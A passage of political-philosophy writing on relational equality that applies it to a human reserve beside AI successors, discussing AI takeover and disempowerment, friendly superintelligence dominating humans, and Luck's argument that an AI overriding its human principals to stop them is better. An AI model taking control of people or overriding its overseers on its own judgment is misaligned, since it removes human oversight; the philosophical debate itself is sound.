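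They test the views with a case called Racist Nurse. A black man is in hospital after a car accident, unable to move or communicate. His nurse, a white racist, aggressively tells him that people like him should not be around.

- On the moralised one-way view, they are socially related, because she treats him in a racist way.
- On the moralised two-way view, they are not, because he can do nothing to her that a relational egalitarian would object to.
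- On the non-moralised one-way view, they are, provided he can hear and understand her, because she communicates with him.
- On the non-moralised two-way view, they are not, because he cannot answer.

If the nurse and patient are not socially related, relational equality does not apply to them, and a relational egalitarian who holds either two-way view must find another reason to condemn the nurse. This is an awkward result because racism is one of the main things relational egalitarians oppose, and the patient's helplessness seems to make the nurse's conduct worse.

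Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen then write that only the moralised one-way view can condemn her. By their own definitions, that seems to be a mistake unless the patient is unconscious. This matters because they use the case, together with one about a dead woman, to argue that relational egalitarians cannot have everything they want.

### Justice and democracy

Many relational egalitarians use their ideal to explain both what justice requires and why democracy is valuable. Kolodny argues that political decisions are special because people usually cannot escape them at will, they are backed by force, and no higher authority can overrule them. On his view, if some people make such decisions for others, the others are their subordinates, so people who are socially related must decide together.

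Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen infer that an account of being socially related must also settle who gets a say. A military junta could hold perfectly fair votes among its officers, but this would not be democracy, because the wrong people would be voting. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen then ask what the four views imply about people who do not exist yet and people who have died.

Living people can communicate with future people by leaving them a letter, and can also wrong them. In one of the article's examples, a white majority amends the constitution so that black citizens will lose the vote thirty years later. Both one-way views therefore make us socially related to future people and imply that they should have a say now, perhaps through a representative. Neither two-way view has these implications, because future people can't reply to us or mistreat us while we are alive. Philosophers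 disagree about whether future people should have a say, so Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen don't count either result against a view.

They think the dead are different. A man's parents die, and each leaves a will asking him to publish a book manuscript. He publishes only his father's, because he believes that women should not write books. He treats his mother in a sexist way, so the moralised one-way view implies that he is socially related to her and that she ought to have a vote. The other three views avoid this because nobody can communicate with the dead, and the dead can't do anything to the living. A grandmother who writes a letter to be read after her death communicates with the reader while she is still alive.

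Almost nobody thinks the dead should vote, which creates what Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen call the justice-democracy dilemma for relational egalitarians. If they adopt the moralised one-way view, they can condemn the son on relational grounds but must also give his dead mother a vote. If they adopt another view, they can deny her a vote but have no relational objection to what he did.

The dilemma depends on the premise that everyone who is socially related must decide together, which Kolodny's reasons only partly support. They apply to people who cannot escape a decision and whom someone can force to obey it. Nobody can force the son's mother to do anything. Nor does A force its school timetable on B, even if sailors from the two societies can talk. If being able to communicate were enough to require a shared vote, A and B could not govern themselves separately once they had learned each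 other's language. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen themselves note that people all over the world can exchange messages, or insults, on the internet, so both two-way views support some form of global democracy.

### Five ways out

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen consider five responses. Relational egalitarians could:

1. offer a theory of justice only;
2. offer a theory of democracy only;
3. find another account of being socially related;
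4. accept an unwelcome result, such as votes for the dead or a sexist act that relational equality does not forbid;
5. hold two separate ideals, one for justice and one for democracy, each with its own account of being socially related.

They reject both narrower theories because relational equality is plausible as an account of both justice and democracy. Accepting an unwelcome result also counts against a theory, though a relational egalitarian could still condemn the son on other grounds.

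If people were socially related only when they had dealt with each other often enough, a racist insult from a stranger in the street would fall outside relational equality. It would also be hard to explain why ten objectionable acts should reach the threshold and eight should not. If being subject to the same state were what made people socially related, the dead might count too, since the state granted Steve Jobs patents after he died. And a government that refused aid to a foreign country out of racism would not violate relational equality, because its victims would live under another state. A relational egalitarian would lose most of the means to criticise A's treatment of B.

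Loidl (2025) gives a more promising account in *On the Nature, Value, and Justification of Egalitarian Social Relations*. He defends a non-moralised view, because a definition that already refers to domination and paternalism tells us little about social relations in general. His view is also one-way, but it is based on influence rather than communication. Two people are socially related if either can influence, in a lasting and not merely occasional way, how the other pursues her aims. A stone that hits a passer-by by accident does not create a social relation. The relation is denser when the influence is more pervasive and inescapable.

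Loidl supports this with a case about two fishing communities on opposite banks of a very wide river. They know of each other but have no trade, laws or communication between them. One community can change the river's currents, and does so often and unpredictably. The other can neither do this nor object to it. The changes wash more fish up on both banks, but the second community can no longer plan its own fishing. Loidl thinks the two communities are plainly socially related. He then supposes that the powerful community writes a code of rules for the river that covers both banks, without the other's knowledge. He argues that the code adds nothing important, because the communities were already connected by one's power to shape what the other could do.

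His account includes future people, whom we can influence, but not past people, whom we can't. It covers the nurse as long as she goes on looking after her patient. It does not cover the son's treatment of his dead mother or a single insult in the street, so it does not fully resolve the dilemma. But it avoids giving the dead a vote and still covers almost everything that relational egalitarians want to condemn, which makes the trade-off much easier to accept.

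Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen think that holding two ideals may be the least bad response, though it would disappoint anyone who, like Anderson, wants a single theory of democratic equality. Kolodny's reasons make this response seem more natural. People who can insult, exploit or dominate one another should not do so, and equality may require nothing more of them. People who must also live under the same enforced decisions need a share in making them. In case 2, B's members could then demand respect from A's members but not seats in A's parliament.

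### The four views in the five cases

For each view, the table shows whether relational equality applies between the members of A and B, not whether they violate it. Case 5 has two columns because A can have power over B whether B's members can send messages to A or cannot reach it at all.

| | 1. Unaware | 2. Aware but apart | 3. Trade | 4. Common rules | 5. A could intervene, and B can send messages | 5. A could intervene, and B cannot reach A |
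|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moralised two-way | No | Yes, if being able to communicate is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, if being able to communicate is enough | No |
| Non-moralised one-way | No | Yes, if being able to communicate is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, if being able to communicate is enough | Yes, if A can send B a message |
| Moralised two-way | No | Yes, since each could insult or cheat the other | Yes | Yes | Yes, since B's members could at least send insults | No, unless B's members can wrong A's without reaching them |
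| Moralised one-way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loidl | No | Only if one could have a lasting influence on the other | Yes, if the trade is regular | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen leave open whether people must communicate to be socially related or only be able to. This makes little difference to their argument but matters a great deal to two societies that want to separate. If people must communicate, either society can end the relation by refusing to answer letters. If being able to is enough, the relation lasts as long as a boat can cross the water, even if both societies forbid sailing.

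Schemmel's test is stricter. It requires interaction, so the demand doesn't arise in case 2, or in case 5 until the fleet sails. Loidl's definition refers to what one party can do to the other, so case 5 satisfies it. But he also writes that only a continuing series of effects creates a social relation. The fleet may meet this requirement without leaving port. If B's government sets its tariffs every year with the fleet in mind, A is already influencing what B's members do.

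### Beyond the other's reach

On both two-way views, one party may escape the demand of equality because the other party cannot reach it. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen come close to showing this with a case from the philosopher Andreas Schmidt. Two countries have nuclear missiles, and whichever fires first will annihilate the other before it can retaliate. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen add that the countries are on distant islands, have incompatible communication systems and know of each other's missiles only from satellite pictures. Each country dominates the other, but the non-moralised two-way view cannot count them as socially related because they cannot communicate. The moralised two-way view can, so Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen think it is the better of the two as an account of justice.

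Now suppose that one country's missiles stop working. It can no longer threaten or wrong the other, which can still destroy it. On the moralised two-way view, the countries are no longer socially related. While they threatened each other equally, each could complain that the other's power violated relational equality. Once only one country can threaten the other, the defenceless country loses that complaint, and the armed one gains a freedom it lacked when it was also under threat.

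The moralised two-way view has one way to avoid this result. The son wronged his mother without reaching her, so perhaps members of the defenceless country can wrong people they cannot reach, for instance by teaching their children that the other islanders are subhuman. The two countries would then still be socially related. But it would be very odd if a people's claim not to live at another's mercy depended on its capacity for racism.

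The best defence of two-way views is that relating as equals is something people do together. If one side can't take part, there may be no relation to make equal. Justice Everywhere's *Relational equality and the status of animals* describes the same difficulty as the first of three apparent obstacles to including animals, since relational equality calls for a kind of reciprocity that they cannot offer. But B's members can treat others as equals. They lack only a means of reaching A, such as a ship or a radio. The paralysed man likewise knows what it is to treat a nurse with respect, and she can treat him as an equal whether or not he can do the same for her.

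A defender of two-way views could add that ordinary morality would still forbid A to kill or steal, and that republican principles such as Pettit's would still forbid it to dominate. This is true, so two-way views don't let A do whatever it likes. But relational egalitarians usually count domination among the relations they oppose. If they object to a landlord's power over his tenant, they should also object when that power grows so great that the tenant can't even write to him.

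Two-way views would also reward the wrong behaviour. To escape the demand, A could jam B's radios, sink B's boats or move its capital beyond the reach of B's ships, while keeping its own fleet ready. Each step would increase A's power over B and bring A closer to owing B nothing under relational equality. Beitz's threshold of interdependence gave a rich society a reason to trade slightly less, but two-way views give a powerful society a reason to destroy weaker societies' ability to respond to it.

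The objection does not apply to every separation that puts one people beyond another's reach. In Rabbit Hunters, if the thieves can neither return nor affect the others from where they are, the distance protects both groups equally. The groups are then no longer socially related on any of the four views, and the victims have only their claim to the stolen rabbits. If the thieves instead camp on a cliff that the others cannot climb, from which they can see every snare and come down whenever they like, they are still socially related to the people below on a one-way view, whether moralised or like Loidl's, even if they never come down. To end the relation, they would have to move somewhere from which they could not come back.

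## The 2020s: separating humans from AI successors

Few groups on Earth can move permanently out of each other's reach. Some writers about the far future imagine separation on a much larger scale. *Sanctuary for Humans*, a forum post, proposes reserving the Earth, or the whole solar system, for humans forever, so that people can think clearly about what should fill the rest of the universe.

The post assumes that people have learned to make advanced AI safe and can therefore decide what the future will be like. They might fill it with biological humans much like themselves, or with something much stranger, such as digital minds, which might be better. The post doubts that people alive now can judge the question fairly, because they have a strong motive to favour any future in which they survive: "It's hard to reason with a gun pointed at your head." A firm promise of sanctuary would remove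 the threat. It would require one star system out of the septillion (10²⁴) that may lie within the part of the universe we could affect.

Suppose that people made this promise and that the rest of the universe went to AI successors, AI systems that hold most power and resources after humans no longer do. Humans would live in a human reserve beside a vastly larger society. Like A and B, the two societies would be separate and unequal, so we can ask the same question about them. But the question arises only if AI successors could have claims on us and owe us something in return.

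### Whether AI systems could be persons

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that AI systems could be full and equal members of society. They start from Rawls's view that anyone who has both moral powers has this status. Such a person can understand and act on principles of justice, and can also work out and pursue her own idea of how to live well. Beitz based global equality on the same powers in 1983. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They don't think any current AI system has the powers, and they doubt that future systems will acquire them by accident, but they think designers may soon be able to build systems that have them.

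Many people will object that a being that feels nothing has no interests and so can't be wronged. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that nobody has an uncontroversial test for sentience, even in humans, and that it would be unfair to make newcomers pass a test we can't pass ourselves. This is a good reason not to demand proof of sentience, but someone could still hold that sentience is what matters, even if we may be unable to find out who has it. The rest of the argument needs to assume only that AI successors are persons, on whatever account of persons is right.

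According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, Rawls held that no one's moral standing varies with how much of the two powers they have. An AI successor that reasoned far better than any human would therefore not have higher moral standing. The summary of a book chapter, *Moral Status and Political Membership* (2023), raises the question of what moral status superintelligent machines might acknowledge in us. On Rawls's view they ought to acknowledge us as equals, though that doesn't mean they would.

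Equal standing need not mean identical rights. Artificial persons might be able to split into many copies, merge again, return to an earlier saved version of themselves and live indefinitely, so Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply extending to them the rights that suit humans. They leave open whether the two kinds of person would share a single constitution or live as separate groups under something like Rawls's law of peoples, and whether a member of one group could choose to live under the other's constitution.

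### Creatures too weak to make their resentment felt

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar worry that artificial persons might have no reason to cooperate with us. They quote Rawls's account of the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation among humans both possible and necessary. Many people live at the same time in the same territory. Their powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, and anyone can be attacked or have his plans blocked if the others unite. Resources are scarce enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but not so scarce that it breaks down.

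An artificial person fits this description badly. It could exist in as many copies as there are computers to run them, and it would need energy instead of food and shelter. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods have no need to live in a city.

Rawls took the idea of these circumstances largely from David Hume. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that justice originates entirely in its usefulness to society. If nature gave everybody all they could want without any effort, rules of property would be useless and nobody would have thought of them. He made a similar point about power in a later passage, quoted in full in Zagorac's *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (2015). Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us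 or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would require nothing of us. They could own nothing that we wished to take: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

Hume's readers naturally picture themselves as the stronger species. If AI successors are stronger than us, we would hold the human reserve only by their permission, as the weaker creatures in Hume's example hold their possessions. The successors might leave us the solar system for a billion years, but on Hume's view they would do us no injustice by taking it back.

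Zagorac argues that humanity, in Hume's sense of a disinterested concern for others, gives the weak too little protection. It can extend to any creature that feels, but people mostly act on it within a narrow circle and are not considered vicious for going no further. When the sufferer is far away, it is easy to assume someone nearer will help. If AI successors resembled Hume's people in this respect, moving humans to a distant reserve would reduce the only protection Hume thought the weak had.

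If the circumstances of justice are existence conditions, in Abizadeh's sense, then Hume was right that the strong owe the weak no justice. But a society could then free itself from duties of justice by becoming strong enough, the same unwelcome result that two-way views of social relations produced. Alternatively, the circumstances may only explain why self-interested people would accept the demands of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar read Rawls this way, and they hold that differences between humans and artificial persons affect what each can claim but do not remove the grounds for those claims. On this reading, AI successors would owe us justice but might lack a selfish motive to provide it.

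### The case that separation ends the demands

After a clean separation, humans and AI successors would have almost no relationship with one another. No AI successor would employ a human, command one or keep one waiting. The two groups would share no government, property law or basic collective goods, so the grounds of equality that Nagel, Blake and Sangiovanni proposed would all be missing. AI successors might be far richer than humans without ranking above them, just as Kolodny's rabbit thieves do not rank above the victims they never meet again.

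One can even argue that living together would be worse for relational equality than living apart. If 10¹⁰ humans and 10³⁴ AI successors lived under one constitution with one vote each, humans would cast about one vote in every 10²⁴. They would have equal legal rights, but beings who think faster and know more would hold every important office and could outvote them on everything. In a reserve, humans would fill their own offices and judge their lives by their own standards. Miller expects that separate societies won't compare themselves with one another, and this also seems more likely to hold between species than between neighbouring countries.

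Separation would also make it easy to meet humanitarian duties. A ten-billionth of the Sun's output is roughly two thousand times the power humanity uses now. If humans could capture even a small part of the Sun's light, each could have more than enough by any ordinary standard.

AI successors might also have no wish to interfere. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that moderately powerful AI systems would have the strongest motive to control humans, because they could still use our labour and would have something to fear from us. Much stronger systems could do the work better themselves and would have little to fear, so they might leave us alone. Bales adds that they would have one less reason not to harm us.

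This is a strong case for a separation in which neither side can reach the other again. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate us from very distant galaxies in this way, but not from the stars of our own galaxy, which gravity holds together. AI successors who settled among those stars would remain within reach of the reserve for as long as it lasted, more like thieves on a cliff above the camp than thieves who have vanished.

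### One star system in 10²⁴

Two societies that separate have to divide the available resources, and living apart afterward doesn't make the division fair. Someone in A can say that her people built most of their wealth, but in the reserve case most of what is divided is natural resources, such as stars, that nobody built. Beitz's view that each person has an equal initial claim to natural resources therefore applies to this case almost without qualification.

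Suppose that 10¹⁰ humans receive one of 10²⁴ star systems and that AI successors share the rest equally. Each human then has a ten-billionth of a star system. Whether an AI successor has more or less than that depends on how many AI successors there are.

| AI successors | Star systems per AI successor | Star systems per human | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Each AI successor has 10,000 times as much as each human |
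| 10³⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Equal |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | Each human has 100 times as much as each AI successor |

One star system in a septillion could be an equal share, depending on the number of AI successors. With 10³⁰ of them, it would be much too little by Beitz's standard, unless the AI successors' larger share benefited humans. Equal shares would require them to hand over another 9,999 star systems, or about one part in 10²⁰ of what they hold. The main argument for the reserve is that it takes almost nothing from the rest of the universe, and this is an equally good argument for making it ten thousand times larger. But with 10³⁶ AI successors, equal shares would leave humans only a hundredth of the solar system, and humans who had wanted equality might find Rawls's cut-off more attractive.

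A relational egalitarian does not object to any of these ratios as such. The abstract of *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe* reports a common definition, on which two people relate as equals if and only if they regard and treat each other as equals. Neither condition concerns the size of anyone's share. The paper argues that relational egalitarians should drop the requirement that people regard each other as equals. If that is right, an AI successor that did not regard humans as equals could still relate to them as an equal, provided it treated them as equals.

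Relational egalitarians usually worry about gaps in wealth because they can become gaps in power. But power between two societies depends mainly on their total wealth. In every row of the table, the AI successors hold 10²⁴ star systems and the humans hold one, so the humans are just as exposed when individual shares are equal as when each AI successor has 10,000 times as much as each human. Adding 9,999 star systems to the reserve would still leave the AI successors with 10²⁰ times as much as the humans.

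A rule of equal shares per head would also reward whichever side multiplied faster. If 10³⁰ AI successors each made 9,999 copies of themselves, there would be 10³⁴ of them, and the gap per head would disappear without any human receiving anything. Rawls used the example of two countries with different rates of population growth to resist this sort of claim, and the example is more persuasive when a population can double within hours. A distributive egalitarian could respond by fixing each side's share on the day of separation, but someone would still have to decide whom to count on that day, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is any clear answer to how many persons such an AI system contains.

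In *Sanctuary for Humans*, humans propose the division themselves, so they could hardly complain of being robbed. Their descendants could complain, for the same reason as people born into Rawls's pastoral country, because someone born in the reserve a thousand years later will have had no part in giving away the other stars. The AI successors could also complain, since they might not have existed when people settled the terms and might find their makers' planet closed to them forever. One commenter on the post doubts that a person's share of the universe is a fixed quantity that could have been settled beforehand. This is a fair point, but it seems to be a reason to let people reopen the terms rather than to do without fair ones.

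### Who controls the boundary

The post suggests that people "wall off" the solar system for humans only. If an AI successor wanted to live on Mars, humans could not stop it. The exclusion would last only as long as other AI successors enforced or respected it, so humans would depend on the beings they had excluded.

An excluded AI successor could ask for a justification, as Abizadeh thinks foreigners can when a state threatens to use force against them. Humans have a better answer than most rich countries do, because they occupy only one place in 10²⁴, the one where they evolved. The AI successor also would not lose its livelihood, as a weaver from B may if the guards in A send her home. But the AI successor would still have a right to a justification, and that right is already a relation between the two societies.

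AI successors would probably want rules for the humans as well. Bales points out that AI systems might only need to deny us a few dangerous technologies to remove the threat we pose, much as governments already do with their citizens. The successors might forbid the reserve to build AI systems that could rival them, and send inspectors to check. Such a rule could be reasonable. But if the successors alone wrote the list of forbidden technologies, and could add to it whenever they liked, humans would live under laws that others had made for them and govern themselves only in matters the successors didn't care about.

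A joint commission, with an equal vote for each side, would fit the ideal better. It would treat the two societies as equals, as Rawls does with peoples, but it would not give equal weight to persons. With 10³⁴ AI successors, each human's vote would count 10²⁴ times as much as each of theirs. If each person had an equal vote instead, human votes would have almost no effect. Weighting votes unequally seems acceptable for a commission that deals only with the boundary, where each side mainly needs to be able to refuse a change, but it would be much harder to defend for a body that governed the galaxy.

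Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise another problem for any attempt to agree on terms. Rawls's original position requires people to consider what someone in each position could accept, and humans may be unable to do this for an artificial person whose life is nothing like theirs. An artificial person trained on an enormous body of human writing might understand what humans could accept much better than humans understand what it could accept.

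Some recent work on relational equality and AI also concerns borders. According to its abstract, *Dehumanising Borders* (2026) examines whether AI could make it cheaper to reform border controls so that they treat migrants as equals. In that case AI is a tool that states use on people, whereas at the border of a human reserve, AI successors would be among both the guards and the travellers.

### The right to cross

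Individuals may not want what their societies have agreed to. Some humans would find the reserve too small or too quiet, and some AI successors might want to live among the people who made them. It therefore matters whether a member of one group may opt in to the other's constitution. If members have that option, those who stay have in some sense accepted the separation, and their complaints about it are weaker. Without it, some inhabitants of the reserve may feel imprisoned there, even if they are comfortable.

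The right to leave is of little use without somewhere decent to go. A human who moved out would be one of very few humans among beings with greater abilities, and might end up in the position of the Syldavian cleaners in Borduria. The AI successors would therefore owe emigrants equal standing on arrival as well as entry. Blake and Nagel could both agree to this, since the emigrants would then live under the AI successors' law.

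The hardest cases concern people who move from one group to the other by changing themselves. Commenters on *Sanctuary for Humans* discuss the advantages of existing as a digital mind, which include running at different speeds and making copies of oneself. Suppose a woman from the reserve has her mind copied into a computer outside it and later wants to go back to visit her brother. Because the reserve is for humans only, its government has to decide whether she is human. If it says no, it treats someone who remembers growing up there as an alien. If it says yes, she may return with ten thousand copies of herself, each of whom remembers the same childhood.

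### Masters who leave people alone

Once the two societies have settled the shares and the boundary, the AI successors keep nearly all the power. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that this would matter even if they were kind. He begins from a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's republican theory to explain what would be wrong with this. In outline, his argument is:

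1. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, which means without having to take account of the other's interests or opinions.
2. A superintelligent AI, one that greatly exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking, could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
3. However friendly it was, it could therefore interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
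4. It would therefore dominate us, and in Pettit's sense we would not be free.

Sparrow considers several ways in which friendliness might help. The AI might interfere only for our good, but a benevolent dictator does that and is still a dictator. It might ask us what we want and do it. That would be better, but Sparrow thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it when its reasons fail to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. Or the AI might be certain never to want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limit, but he still thinks we would be unfree as long as the AI could harm us if it wanted to. He also doubts that we could build a superintelligence that could never want to harm us.

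None of the four steps refers to how often the parties meet. Sparrow wrote about an AI that rules people or lives among them, so his argument applies equally to AI successors who live many light years away, provided they could come back. The human reserve is then case 5 on a much larger scale. If humans choose their policies partly by considering what the successors might think, they will behave like Sparrow's pets, who try to please their owners so that they will keep being fed.

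The comparison with pets may understate humans' claim to relational equality, but this does not weaken the argument. Philosophers disagree about whether people can owe animals relational equality. Magaña (2025) discusses three reasons for doubt: animals cannot reciprocate, they lack a sense of self-worth that a hierarchy could injure, and many philosophers deny that they are our moral equals. Magaña thinks relational egalitarians can answer all three. Humans in a reserve would raise none of these doubts. They could treat AI successors as equals, they would know when others looked down on them, and if they have the two moral powers, they are the AI successors' equals in Rawls's sense.

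### Whether being dominated is always bad

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument also implies that we should not want a perfectly good God to exist. Like a friendly superintelligence, such a God would dominate us, because God could interfere in our lives and we could not prevent it or remove God from power. Luck finds no relevant difference between God and a friendly AI. Anyone who would welcome such a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free.

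He supports this with a story in which technology makes future humans rich and corrupt, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might ever threaten their comforts. In one version, their AI can't act against their interests, so they destroy or dominate sentient life everywhere. In another, the AI can act against their interests and stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates humanity. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible, short of removing a good agent's power to interfere when it is right to do so. He compares this with the position of children, whose parents inevitably have some arbitrary power over them.

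Luck's last example is nearly the same as the human reserve. He imagines an alien civilisation that could interfere with us if it wished, but is so benevolent and intelligent that it would interfere only when that was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed.

Luck is probably right about this, but relational egalitarians need not wish the AI were absent. Someone can be glad to have a kind and powerful neighbour and still want the neighbour to accept limits. His story about the corrupt humans gives AI successors a legitimate reason to keep some power over the reserve, since its inhabitants might otherwise attack somebody. But that doesn't justify unlimited power, just as the need to stop murderers doesn't justify a police force that answers to no one. The comparison with children is weaker still, because parents are supposed to bring up children who will one day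 be their equals, while the inhabitants of the reserve would never become equals. Luck does not claim that humans are too immature to govern themselves, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

### Limits that the strong could accept

Sparrow's test may also be too strict. A small minority in a democracy can't overthrow the government by itself, and Luxembourg can't defeat its neighbours. Both may still be free in Pettit's sense if other people would reliably come to their defence. Humans in a reserve might be free in the same way if AI successors were bound by rules that other AI successors enforced.

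Bales mentions in a note that a group of AI systems might build institutions that limit what its members can do to humans, or that make their power over humans legitimate. He thinks this unlikely, but he assumes that AI systems would not care whether humans flourish. *Sanctuary for Humans* instead assumes that people have succeeded in making AI safe, which makes such institutions at least conceivable. They might include independent courts that humans could use and a rule that no single group of AI successors may approach the reserve with enough force to seize it.

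An objector can answer that humans would still be relying on the goodwill of the strong, as in Hume's passage. In an ordinary republic, people defend a minority's rights partly because they may need the same protection themselves, but AI successors would never need protection or help from humans. However, some AI successors might be far more powerful than others. The weaker ones would then have their own reasons to uphold a rule that the strong may not dominate the weak, and humans, as the weakest of all, would benefit from it. Such a rule would be much safer for humans than a special favour, which the AI successors could withdraw without endangering anyone else.

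Bales distinguishes domination from two other kinds of disempowerment. People are incapacitated when they lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchised when humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. A secure reserve would prevent domination and incapacitation but not disenfranchisement, because AI successors would decide what happens in almost all of the universe. A commenter on the post makes a similar distinction between humanity getting to live and humanity keeping control of the future. On most theories, lacking control over distant events is not an injustice. The citizens of B don't govern A, but they can still be the equals of A's citizens.

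### Claims that never depended on contact

Some claims, including humanitarian duties, Rawls's duty of assistance and Beitz's claim to natural resources, would hold even under perfect separation because they don't depend on contact. If the reserve's farms failed and its inhabitants were starving, any AI successors who knew and could help would have a duty to do so, even if the two societies had never traded or shared laws.

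Debts from past contact are different because they would remain after humans and AI successors separated. AI successors might owe something to the people whose writings trained their ancestors, much as the Bordurians owe something to the Syldavians who worked for them. Humans might owe something to AI systems that had worked for them without pay or any right to refuse, if those systems were already persons.

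Separation also raises the question of what people may do out of sight. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* objects to giving everyone a share of the universe to run as they please. If one person in a thousand wants to do something that nearly everyone else abhors, such as torturing digital copies of a politician they hate, they will be free to do it. Similarly, if the two societies are separate, humans in the reserve might create artificial persons and keep them as slaves, or the AI successors might sort their own copies into castes.

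Someone who thinks equality is required only among people who are socially related can still condemn this slavery, because the slaves and their owners are socially related. It is less clear whether outsiders have any duty to respond. If Nagel is right about the duty to protect foreigners' basic rights, or Cossette-Lefebvre about opposing hierarchy anywhere, AI successors might have to inspect the reserve to a degree that humans had hoped to escape. Letting anyone who is badly treated leave would make inspection less necessary, which is another reason for a right to cross the boundary.

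Sparrow ends by saying that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do research on AI at all. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar end by asking whether we ought to bring artificial persons into existence, since we can't choose whether to respect them once they are here. They cite a recent declaration, backed by a range of political and civil organisations, that nobody should design AI systems that deserve personhood. If people followed this advice, there would be no AI successors with claims on us, and no boundary to justify to them. The people who decide whether to create them will also be deciding for later generations of humans, some of whom might have preferred to live alongside artificial persons.
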